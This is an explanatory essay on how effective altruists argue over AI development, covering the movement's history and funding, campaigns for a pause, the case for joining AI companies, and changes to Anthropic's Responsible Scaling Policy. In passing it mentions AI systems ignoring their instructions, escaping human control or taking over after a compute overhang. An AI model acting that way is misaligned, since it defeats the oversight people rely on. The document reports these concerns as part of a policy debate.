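# How effective altruism's position on AI development has been interpreted and contested

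## What effective altruism is and how it came to work on AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to help others most and then do it. Some critics accuse it of trying to slow AI development and others of building AI itself, two accusations that are hard to reconcile. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article for the student-run *Stanford Review*, alleges that effective altruists planned a campaign to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown of AI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable AI models, "basically an EA organization".

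### A method and a movement

Effective altruism is both a way of thinking and a group of people. Those who think this way compare their options before giving money away or choosing a job, and use evidence and careful reasoning to judge which would do the most good, rather than choosing whichever cause happens to appeal to them. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, says in *Frequent questions & honest objections* that this requires only two ethical beliefs: that helping others matters, and that doing more good is better than doing less, all else being equal. Many utilitarians (people who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce) like the idea, but a Christian or a believer in individual rights can accept it too. The Centre also rejects violating people's rights for the sake of a better outcome, and it leaves each person to decide how much to give.

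The people in effective altruism are harder to define, since the movement has no membership. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement, refers to tens of thousands of people around the world. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of respondents leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32.

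### From a pond to a pledge

Most accounts of the movement begin with Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a small child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that you ought to wade in, even though it would ruin your clothes. Singer explains this with the principle that if you can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to. The principle applies no matter how far away the person is or how many others could help. So if the price of a suit would save a child in Bengal, you ought to send the money, just as you ought to ruin your clothes to save the child in the pond.

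Not everyone accepts Singer's step from saving a drowning child to helping people in Bengal. In 2006 the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that if only results count, perhaps the man in the expensive suit should let the child drown, sell the suit and save several children elsewhere. Appiah thought that conclusion plainly wrong, but William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, has accepted something close to it. Asked in a 2015 debate whether to rescue a child or a Picasso from a burning building, MacAskill chose the Picasso, to sell it for charity. He later endorsed a milder definition of effective altruism, in which people do the most good they can without breaking other obligations, such as those to people nearby.

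Singer's argument that people should help also leaves open where they should give. That choice matters a great deal if charities differ as much as effective altruists think. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimates that the best global health charities are around 100 times as cost-effective as average ones. If so, a donor who chooses an average one forgoes about 99% of the good the gift could have done.

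Two Oxford philosophers, MacAskill and Toby Ord, founded the first organisation based on that idea, Giving What We Can, in 2009. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, which applies the same reasoning to careers and is named after the number of hours in a working life. Neither group had a good word for the people it was attracting. In an October 2011 email quoted in Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill told colleagues that the current term was "do-gooder", "and it sucks". After brainstorming and a vote, the two groups named their umbrella body the "Centre for Effective Altruism". It became a registered charity in 2012, and the movement took its name from the charity.

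### Who does what, and who pays

Giving What We Can still runs the pledge, which more than 11,000 people have taken, and 80,000 Hours still gives career advice, though that advice has changed a good deal. GiveWell, which two former hedge-fund employees started in 2007, studies charities and recommends a handful, mostly in global health. By the Centre for Effective Altruism's count, GiveWell has directed $2.6 billion to programmes that have saved an estimated 340,000 lives. The Centre itself runs conferences and an online forum, supports local groups and manages four grantmaking funds. *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre's report on 2025, lists 66 staff and yearly operating costs of $21.8 million.

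The big money comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its largest funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna; other donors supplied a little over $200 million. Coefficient Giving also pays much of the cost of running the movement itself. It has been the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and figures in EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* show that it had given the Centre more than $34.7 million by August 2022. Nearly $14 million more had come from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

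None of these bodies can set policy for the others. The Centre cannot tell GiveWell which charities to recommend, for example, and nobody can expel an effective altruist for their views on AI. The movement has no leader or spokesperson, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), and Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, considers that a good thing.

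That describes formal authority rather than influence. The Centre wants a "leading role" in setting common goals and steering towards them, and it counts dependence on a single funder among the movement's risks. In *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* (2023), MacAskill judged the movement very decentralised in who owns its organisations but only moderately so in who makes decisions. He thought this the worst of both worlds, because outsiders see effective altruism as a single body while insiders assume that somebody at the centre is dealing with each problem. A large funder also has considerable influence over which grantees can afford to hire, though it cannot order them to hold an opinion.

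### From malaria nets to AI

In *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, Puel (2026) asks, in roughly these words, how a method for judging anti-poverty programmes came to serve the giants of AI. The word "serve" is contentious, but effective altruism's move from poverty to AI is not hard to follow.

Social ties partly explain why effective altruism came to work on AI. While Ord and MacAskill were recruiting donors, other people were already worrying about machines more intelligent than humans. They gathered at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Ord also worked, at the Singularity Institute in California, and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well. These groups overlapped with the charity evaluators from the late 2000s on, so the movement's early members were in contact with people concerned about AI before the movement had a name.

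The rest is argument. Within global health, researchers can compare programmes with a common unit, the disability-adjusted life year, which combines how severe a condition is with how many people it affects. No such unit covers malaria, factory farming and nuclear war together. For choices between whole causes, effective altruists therefore use three rougher tests, and the same questions head the research agenda in Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already goes into it. Tractability is how far extra effort would move it. Put as a formula, the tests multiply:

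good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more spending) × (% more spending per extra dollar)

The terms on the right are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The units in the middle cancel, which leaves good per dollar. Here is a comparison of two causes, each offered an extra $10 million. All the numbers are invented.

| | A common disease | An unlikely catastrophe |
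|---|---|---|
| Scale: healthy years at stake | 200 million | 100 million (a 1% chance of losing 10 billion) |
| Current yearly spending | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Neglectedness: rise in spending from $10 million | 0.1% | 20% |
| Tractability: share solved per 1% more spending | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Healthy years gained | 100,000 | 400,000 |

The catastrophe is half the size of the disease and 25 times harder to make progress on, but extra money spent on it does four times as much good because it is 200 times more neglected. This pattern drew effective altruists to problems most people had never considered. The ranking depends heavily on the estimate of the catastrophe's tractability, which rests on somebody's judgement, whereas researchers can estimate the disease's tractability from trials. If the catastrophe were ten times less tractable,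 the disease would rank well above it. The catastrophe's advantage would also shrink as spending on it grew. If that spending rose to $5 billion, the same $10 million would buy only 4,000 healthy years.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, changes this calculation by increasing the scale of some problems. Far more people may live in the future than have lived so far, and longtermists see no reason to care less about them because they are born later. They therefore give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of what the future could hold. Suppose the catastrophe in the table would end humanity, which would otherwise have survived for another thousand years with a steady population of ten billion. The loss is then 10 trillion healthy years instead of 10 billion, and the gain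 from $10 million rises from 400,000 years to 400 million. The catastrophe would now rank first even if it were a thousand times less tractable.

To a longtermist, this follows from taking future people seriously. A sceptic may reply that the method began by requiring measured results but now rests entirely on one number that nobody can measure. The Centre for Effective Altruism concedes that nobody can run a controlled trial on preventing a nuclear war, but says people can still reason about such risks by considering both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. That seems fair, but it does not make the estimates any better.

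Many effective altruists do not hold the longtermist view. *Inside effective altruism* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) describes it as a growing strain within the movement, popular with an elite in technology and politics. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, the movement's first candidate for office, lost a primary in Oregon on a longtermist platform that many voters found far-fetched.

The case for working on AI does not depend on longtermism. If advanced AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected toll would be about 80 million deaths, even without counting future generations. Someone who cares only about living people could therefore make AI a priority, but they would still need to ask whether the 1% estimate is about right and whether anyone can do much about the risk.

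In the mid-2010s AI did well on the tests of scale and neglectedness but poorly on tractability. The possible scale was enormous, and when Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, very few philanthropists took the risk seriously. But the field had few qualified people and no clear idea of what would help. In its letter, the funder describes its early grants as highly speculative. Some people inside the organisation were unconvinced. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, was working on global health at the time and doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as colleagues thought.

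The money largely funded people to work on AI safety. One 2019 grant of $250,000 supported a student side project, a summer course for software engineers who wanted to enter the field. The course, now called MATS, has grown from five participants to around 100 at a time. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, a fair number of them at the largest AI companies. By 2025 Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research had reached $157 million a year, up from $46 million in 2024. The work was clearly less neglected by then, but Coefficient Giving considered it more tractable, because better models gave researchers more to experiment on.

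AI has not displaced the older causes. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in an article carried by eNCA that global health has received much more money than AI for many years. But by then, people from the movement had spread through the AI industry. Forlini describes them going to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind believing that AI could do great good but could also destroy humanity.

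### What "accelerating AI" can mean

Accelerating AI means making advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. People who accuse effective altruists of this, or defend them against the charge, often have different things in mind.

A person who thinks that advanced AI will cure diseases, or fill the universe with happy minds, has a reason to want it soon and may deliberately try to speed up its development. Evidence that someone intended this comes from what they have said and written about their aims.

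Acceleration can also be a side effect. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*), hoping to influence how the company handled safety. Whatever the funder intended, the grant accelerated AI if it helped OpenAI build faster than it would have without the money. It may not have, because OpenAI might have found the same sum elsewhere within weeks.

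Declining to oppose AI companies is another possible form of acceleration. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to these companies and too open to handing the future to AI. A movement could fit that description without having sped up the development of any model. Whether its restraint counts as acceleration depends on the comparison. AI development may be years further along than it would be if effective altruists had used their money and contacts to fight the companies, but their silence made no difference compared with a world without effective altruists.

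Someone can accelerate AI in one sense but not in others. An engineer might join an AI company to make its models safer, sign a public call for a slowdown, and fix a fault at work that lets the next model ship a month early. That engineer has accelerated AI as a side effect, but did not intend to and has publicly called for the opposite.

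## The case effective altruists make for slowing AI down

For years, most people in and around effective altruism who feared advanced AI tried to make it safe, and very few tried to delay it. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, asked why. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) described a community that took care not to speed AI up but dismissed any attempt to slow it down. Grace found it odd that people had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superhuman AI of perfect goodness, yet thought it delusional to try to persuade other humans to wait.

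Grace had collected the reasons people gave for not trying to slow AI down. The blogger Scott Alexander had set out three: a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies, the whole world would never agree to one, and asking for it would betray friends at the AI companies whose goodwill the safety community needed. Grace suspected that people also had less respectable motives. Some hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others disliked sounding like Luddites, or heard "slow down AI" and thought of sabotage. Her first guess was that slowing AI would "probably" be wise, though she did not claim to know. Her main complaint was that people had stopped thinking about it.

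### Technologies that people left alone

Grace thinks history contradicts the common belief that if a technology is possible and profitable, somebody will build it. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Early recombinant DNA researchers organised a moratorium on their own work, then agreed on lasting rules at the Asilomar conference. Hardly anyone edits the genes of human embryos, although a country might gain from it, and China imprisoned a scientist who did. Different countries arrived at this restraint without a treaty. She also lists nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning.

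These cases show that caution can hold back a valuable technology for decades, but they are weaker evidence that it can hold back AI. Nobody was earning billions from human cloning when governments banned it. Nuclear energy is also an awkward precedent, because some of the countries that held back reactors kept their nuclear weapons. The vaccine ban may well have led to many deaths, and opponents of a pause fear that delaying AI would do the same.

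Grace suggests fairly mundane ways to slow AI down, such as talking researchers and funders out of risky projects, restricting the supply of computing power, publishing fewer results that would help AI progress, or getting companies to agree in advance on when they would stop. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant company leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown.

### When a race is worth running

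Grace uses a simple game to answer the objection that if the United States held back, China or a less careful company might build the AI first. Two players each decide whether to build. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In another version, everyone loses ten units if anyone builds, because the AI destroys everything. In a milder version, the chance of destruction is 50%. The table gives one player's payoff in each version.

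| | Arms race | Certain destruction | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In the arms race, you do better by building, whatever the rival does. If building means certain destruction, you do better by holding back, even when the rival builds. If the chance of destruction is 50%, you do better by matching the rival. When they build, building gets you −6 instead of −10, and when they hold back, holding back gets you 0 instead of −1.

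With these payoffs, building is always best if the risk is below 45%, and copying the rival is best if it is between 45% and 90%. But Grace made the numbers up, and they treat extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse than that, the lower limit falls to about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. The change matters because the typical machine-learning researcher in the surveys she cites puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at only 5 to 10%. The original payoffs favor building at that level of risk, which looks bad for her case. With the revised payoffs, someone who believes in a 10% risk should want both sides to stop, but should not stop alone. The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

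The game leaves out the important fact that developers decide whether to build AI one step at a time, each time choosing whether to make the next model a bit better than the last. Most such steps are profitable and do no great harm. Nobody knows which step would be fatal, so it is hard to get everyone to stop before it.

In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed. She supposes that an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, that the rival spends nothing on safety, and that half of your safety work carries over to the rival's AI. Your best choice is to put everything into safety, even though you are then certain to lose the race, because getting the rival halfway to safety is worth more than winning with an unsafe AI. This result depends heavily on the rival using your research, and Grace admits that her models "probably aren't very good".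 But they do show that "we must race" needs an argument, which most people who say it haven't given.

She also objects to the habit of asking only what Americans should do. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose that both slow down. Even a short delay could be valuable, since a year would give safety researchers more time and give governments and voters a chance to change their minds.

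Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is much firmer. She now considers the danger of regulating AI too much minuscule compared with the danger of regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last for ages, since people would hardly forget about something so useful. She compares people who worry that it would to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

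### Elmore and the pause campaign

Holly Elmore has gone much further than Grace. She organised effective altruists at Harvard and worked at the think tank Rethink Priorities, then left to campaign for a pause and founded PauseAI US. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she calls for an indefinite global halt to AI more advanced than what exists. In practice, this would cover any training that takes significantly more resources.

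Elmore doubts that much useful safety research can happen until outside authorities have the power to stop the AI companies. She also thinks that people who join a company to change it come to share their colleagues' outlook, and are clever enough to find reasons for staying. She thinks public campaigning helps even if it never wins a full pause, because it makes milder safety measures easier to pass. In June 2025, in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she accused effective altruists of "a serious courage problem", saying they feared going against the companies and losing face with their friends.

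By about the end of 2025, Elmore no longer counted herself an effective altruist. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she says that Coefficient Giving gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that it was serving Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone doesn't show that, since, as one reader pointed out, a funder may turn down a group because it strongly opposes the work or because it likes something else slightly better. PauseAI US did find other backers, including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. PauseAI US had three staff and a yearly budget of about $440,000, far smaller than Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research.

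Ordinary members were friendlier than Elmore's account suggests. In a 2024 vote on the EA Forum, the movement's online forum, over how to divide a donation fund, PauseAI US ranked very well, though not high enough to receive any money. Elmore announced in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI company. One reader replied that her earlier posts had helped persuade them to give PauseAI $30,000. Another cited a survey in which only 5% of Forum users wanted to accelerate AI. A third thought the survey missed the point, since her real target was people who expect AI to kill everyone but stay on good terms with those building it.

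Readers also argued about Elmore's tone. Some thought that calling a whole community complicit would drive away people who were undecided. One reader disagreed and suspected that the accusation attracted people already disillusioned with effective altruism. Elmore said she wanted people to join because they believed in the work, whether or not anyone was nice to them.

PauseAI, a separate international group, has had money troubles. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a mass movement would make governments more likely to act, and that funders have badly neglected the idea. A reader in the Forum discussion of their appeal asked whether volunteers knew the money would last only until October. That November, Gates (2026) made a similar complaint about the whole field in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and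 volunteers*, adding that the window for slowing AI was probably short.

The campaign reaches well beyond effective altruism. PauseAI signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

### Miller and moral stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who teaches a course on the psychology of effective altruism, thinks shame may be the best way to oppose AI development. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, Miller (2023) described what might happen if the public came to see AI research as evil. Talented people would move to video games or cybersecurity, investors would sell, and banks, landlords and computing suppliers would refuse to deal with AI companies. Laws would follow, as he thinks bans on chemical weapons and human cloning followed public revulsion.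 He took no position at that point on whether such a backlash would be good.

Miller (2025) argues that effective altruists undermine their own warnings about AI. He says a parent who thought someone was about to kill their children would denounce that person, yet effective altruists warn that AI companies may kill everyone's children and still share houses with the companies' staff. Miller thinks ordinary people notice this and conclude that the danger isn't real. He wants the movement to ostracise people who work on advanced AI, including safety researchers at the companies, and to welcome them back if they leave and speak out.

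Several readers who agreed that the work was terrible still objected to calling the people doing it evil. One argued that the label shuts down communication and makes it harder for someone to change their mind gradually. Miller accepted that he was being polarising, but said that ten years of friendly conversation had failed and that AI's abilities kept pulling further ahead of safety research. An OpenAI researcher who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) told him that the tactic would not work on people like them, and that radicals often set their own causes back.

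Miller's 2023 essay contains a better objection than any of these. He observes that fields with a long history of stigma, such as intelligence research, have filled up with people who don't mind being hated. The same could happen in AI, with shame driving out the scrupulous first and leaving the work to people who care less what others think. He replies that AI researchers have had no practice at being unpopular, so most would leave. That may be right, but the few who stayed would still have the companies' money and computers.

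Miller has also attacked 80,000 Hours for advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. In an exchange in his *All of Geoffrey Miller's Comments + Replies*, he calls AI an "evil and reckless industry" and says nobody should join it to improve it. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours answered that its job board does not list roles that advance frontier models' abilities, only ones that can contribute meaningfully to safety. Someone else asked whether Miller wouldn't rather have a careful person take a job that somebody would fill anyway.

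### What they are asking for

Grace, Elmore and Miller all want AI development to slow down, but they don't want the same policy.

The mildest proposal is a conditional pause, which begins only if a set condition is met, such as a model failing a safety test. Grace suggests that companies agree on the conditions beforehand, much as the geneticists did at Asilomar. A company gives up nothing until its model fails the test, but it may then find it difficult to accept the result and pause.

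Elmore wants the halt to start now. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she says PauseAI US wants an international treaty to stop frontier development until representative oversight exists and the work can continue safely. The pause is therefore "indefinite" because it has no fixed end date, not because it is meant to be permanent.

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is narrower because it would allow today's models and perhaps somewhat better ones. Miller called for a worldwide shutdown of work on superintelligence in a speech to American conservatives, published as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025). Such a ban has attracted a wide range of supporters, but someone would have to define where superintelligence begins, and companies are likely to approach it one model at a time.

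People can put pressure on the AI industry without waiting for a treaty, by protesting or refusing to work for AI companies. PauseAI keeps to lawful, non-violent protest. Elmore says she expelled the founders of a rival group, Stop AI, because they wanted to break the law. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a Forum member says they found a PauseAI gathering for protest and lobbying more reasonable than they had expected, and left more sympathetic.

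People can accept one of these proposals and reject the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legal limits on the pace of development while opposing a general pause.

### Would a pause backfire?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told Grace that slowing AI could make a later takeover by AI easier. For example, governments might stop companies from training bigger models for four years while chips and algorithms keep improving. If the same money buys twice as much effective computing each year, a company could use 16 times as much for its first model after the pause. AI would then advance in one leap instead of four steps, without the intermediate models in which researchers might have spotted problems while they were still small. People in the field call the stored-up computing power an overhang.

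Grace considers some arguments of this kind plausible, but says they could go either way. One answer is to limit chips as well as training, a measure already on her list. Another is to lift the pause in stages, so that companies take the four steps one after another. A treaty body could insist on that, whereas a voluntary pause would probably end with companies rushing ahead. Better algorithms are harder to control because researchers can develop many of them on small models that inspectors would not notice. The objection is therefore strong against a short pause that ends all at once, but weaker against a long one with controls on hardware.

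Shah also feared that a slowdown would mostly affect the more careful developers. If the public demanded limits, those limits might bind the companies that talk openly about dangerous AI and employ safety teams, but miss those that say they are only making useful tools. A rule based on the amount of computing used in training would largely avoid this, because it would apply whatever a company said it was making.

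Other countries are a harder problem. In the 2023 Forum debate under *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant argued that a halt by a single country would favour the least responsible developers, and that nobody could yet monitor a global one, let alone enforce it. Elmore wants a global pause, so the first objection doesn't apply to her demand, but the one about monitoring does. Grace replies that a Chinese government that understood the danger would have its own reasons to stop. That works if both governments think the risk is high, but if they think it is low, each will want the other to stop first.

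Another fear is that safety researchers will lose their influence with AI companies if they campaign. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, predicted that AI developers would see them as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace accepts that developers might retaliate, but she rejects the idea that campaigning would be a betrayal, since nobody has a right to endanger the world undisturbed. Many AI researchers are themselves worried about the danger. People with no friends in the industry could also do the campaigning, so that insiders could keep their relationships.

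Elmore and Miller reject that division of labour. They think the insiders' influence has achieved very little, and that their presence makes the companies look more responsible than they are.

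## The case for working inside the AI companies

Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. In November 2025 he nevertheless joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives his reasons for the move, along with many reasons to think it might be a mistake.

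### Why join a company you are afraid of

Proponents of joining AI companies argue that somebody will build advanced AI whatever careful people do, so staying away would only leave the work to people who worry less. This argument holds only if careful people don't make things worse by joining.

Grace's game shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the rival will build in any case, with a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that extinction is ten times worse than losing the race. You do better by building too, unless your joining adds more than 8 percentage points to the risk. If extinction is a hundred times worse than losing, the limit falls to 0.8 points. Longtermists think extinction is far more than a hundred times worse, so for them almost all that matters is whether joining raises or lowers the risk.

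People who favour joining AI companies argue that it lowers the risk from AI, partly because safety research needs the companies' frontier models. Some faults may appear only in the most capable models. This argument holds only if outsiders can't get good enough access and the research makes AI safer by more than the company's other work makes it more dangerous.

A careful company among the leading AI developers can also set norms. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. This argument assumes that rivals will copy precautions even when they are expensive. Publishing a framework is cheap, so the example doesn't test that assumption.

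A company with many customers can also influence the law by showing legislators that a safety measure works at scale, which a small charity cannot do. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and former head of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, says policymakers care enormously about which measures are feasible without slowing the industry much. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he concludes that governments will find it much easier to require what companies already do. For this to reduce the largest risks, though, the company must also argue for rules that would hurt its business.

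Finally, employees may be able to restrain their employer if they are hard to replace and enough of them will risk their jobs. In early 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The two companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. The letter is good evidence that staff will object, but it doesn't show that their objections will change what the companies do.

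### Carlsmith's reasons and doubts

Carlsmith's main reason for going is the job itself. He thinks that deciding what character to give a possibly superhuman AI is an unprecedented problem that suits his background in philosophy. He concedes that most of the danger may come from AIs that ignore their instructions, however well written. But he argues that an obedient AI could still cause a catastrophe, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and that good instructions may also help against people who would use AI to seize power.

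He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. But he says a fair comparison must also consider what its staff would otherwise be doing. Many might be doing safety research for charities or governments, and he accepts that the company may already employ too many of the people who worry about AI.

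Carlsmith thinks it could be right for him to work at Anthropic even if the company does more harm than good. A new employee tends to strengthen whatever a company is already doing, so joining a harmful company is harmful by default, but a particular job can do enough good to outweigh that harm. He knows people working on safety at institutions he considers much worse than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to stay.

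He shares several of the pause campaigners' views. He wants a global system that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk, and he thinks the only respectable reason for a company to try is that somebody else would do it anyway. But he doesn't want everyone to work only on restraint, because a pause is usually meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic should simply stop, even if it might wish every company would, because some competitors intend to continue whatever anyone else does.

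He takes a bleak view of Anthropic's plans. He describes the best available plan for making superintelligence safe as either getting lucky or having weaker AIs solve the problem in time, and he considers this nowhere near good enough. He thinks Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race by itself, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. In a footnote, he says he is wary of any case for the company that relies on it doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. This is a large concession, because a careful company would probably matter most when being careful is expensive.

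Carlsmith also worries that his presence will make people trust Anthropic more than they should. Partly for that reason, he lists his disagreements with it. He is more worried about AI escaping human control than he thinks the typical employee is, he might have pushed harder for regulation, and he thinks it was bad that the company once used secret agreements not to criticise it. He needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there but is otherwise free to write, and he says he will have a strong reason to leave if he turns out not to have that freedom. These disclosures help anyone who reads his long post, but far more people will learn only that someone well known for worrying about AI took a job at Anthropic, which is the effect Elmore and Miller complain about.

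One reader said the post fully justified not working at Anthropic but somehow reached the opposite conclusion, and thought Carlsmith should campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the same objections differently. The first reader does identify a gap, since Carlsmith says he won't explain how he compared the job with his alternatives, which is the comparison that matters most to an effective altruist.

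### Rivals who would not stop

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to its president, which he disclosed in *We're Not Ready* while he was still at Open Philanthropy. His case for participation depends on a claim about the other companies.

Karnofsky strongly disagrees with the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slowed down but none dares to go first. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a pause by Anthropic as a chance to overtake it. If so, Anthropic would lose its influence by pausing, and the world would gain very little time. He declines to name these companies, which makes the claim hard to check.

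Karnofsky also thinks about safety differently from most people who want a pause. He looks for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", because he thinks each improvement makes disaster somewhat less likely. On that view, a company does something valuable by adopting many precautions that do little harm to its business. Much of the quarrel between insiders and campaigners is about whether he is right. If only drastic measures can make superintelligence safe, such precautions achieve little, and the company has mainly added another competitor to the race.

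He says that pausing to sound the alarm could at some point be Anthropic's best option, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance.

### From holding back to leading

Anthropic's record offers some evidence on whether a careful company stays careful. Some of its early investors seem to have got the impression that it had committed not to push the frontier, meaning not to build models more capable than anyone else's. Carlsmith thinks some of the company's public statements also suggested it was reluctant to do so, and that this probably helped its reputation among people who cared about safety. He credits it with taking costly steps to hold back in its early years.

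Anthropic no longer holds back. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June the company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

Carlsmith says that if Anthropic did make a commitment and break it, that counts against trusting its other commitments. He distinguishes this from a sincere reluctance that later gave way. The difference matters more for judging the company's honesty than for predicting its behaviour, because the restraint ended in both cases. According to a critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many employees denied that the company had ever made a promise about the frontier and told the critic to hold it to its scaling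 policy instead.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for dangerous germs, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or could act on their own to a limited degree. The company used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

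Anthropic (2023) said it would stop if its models got ahead of its safeguards: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". A footnote added that catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make such risk acceptable from Anthropic's own. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, described the policy as unilateral and the pause as perhaps its most notable feature. As late as March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

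The company carried out part of this in May 2025, when it put the Level 3 safeguards into effect for the first time, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky is confident that the filters would have been weaker without something like the policy. In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, a change recorded in its version log (2026).

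The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares what the old and new versions require when a very capable model lacks adequate safeguards.

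| Situation | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are racing ahead without strong safeguards | Pause training or delay release | May go ahead, but must explain why in a public report |
| Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Pause training or delay release | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause training or delay release | Delay until Anthropic's safeguards are as good |

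Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that could double the speed of AI progress, and only when it has clear evidence about its rivals. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must both approve. The company must also publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them.

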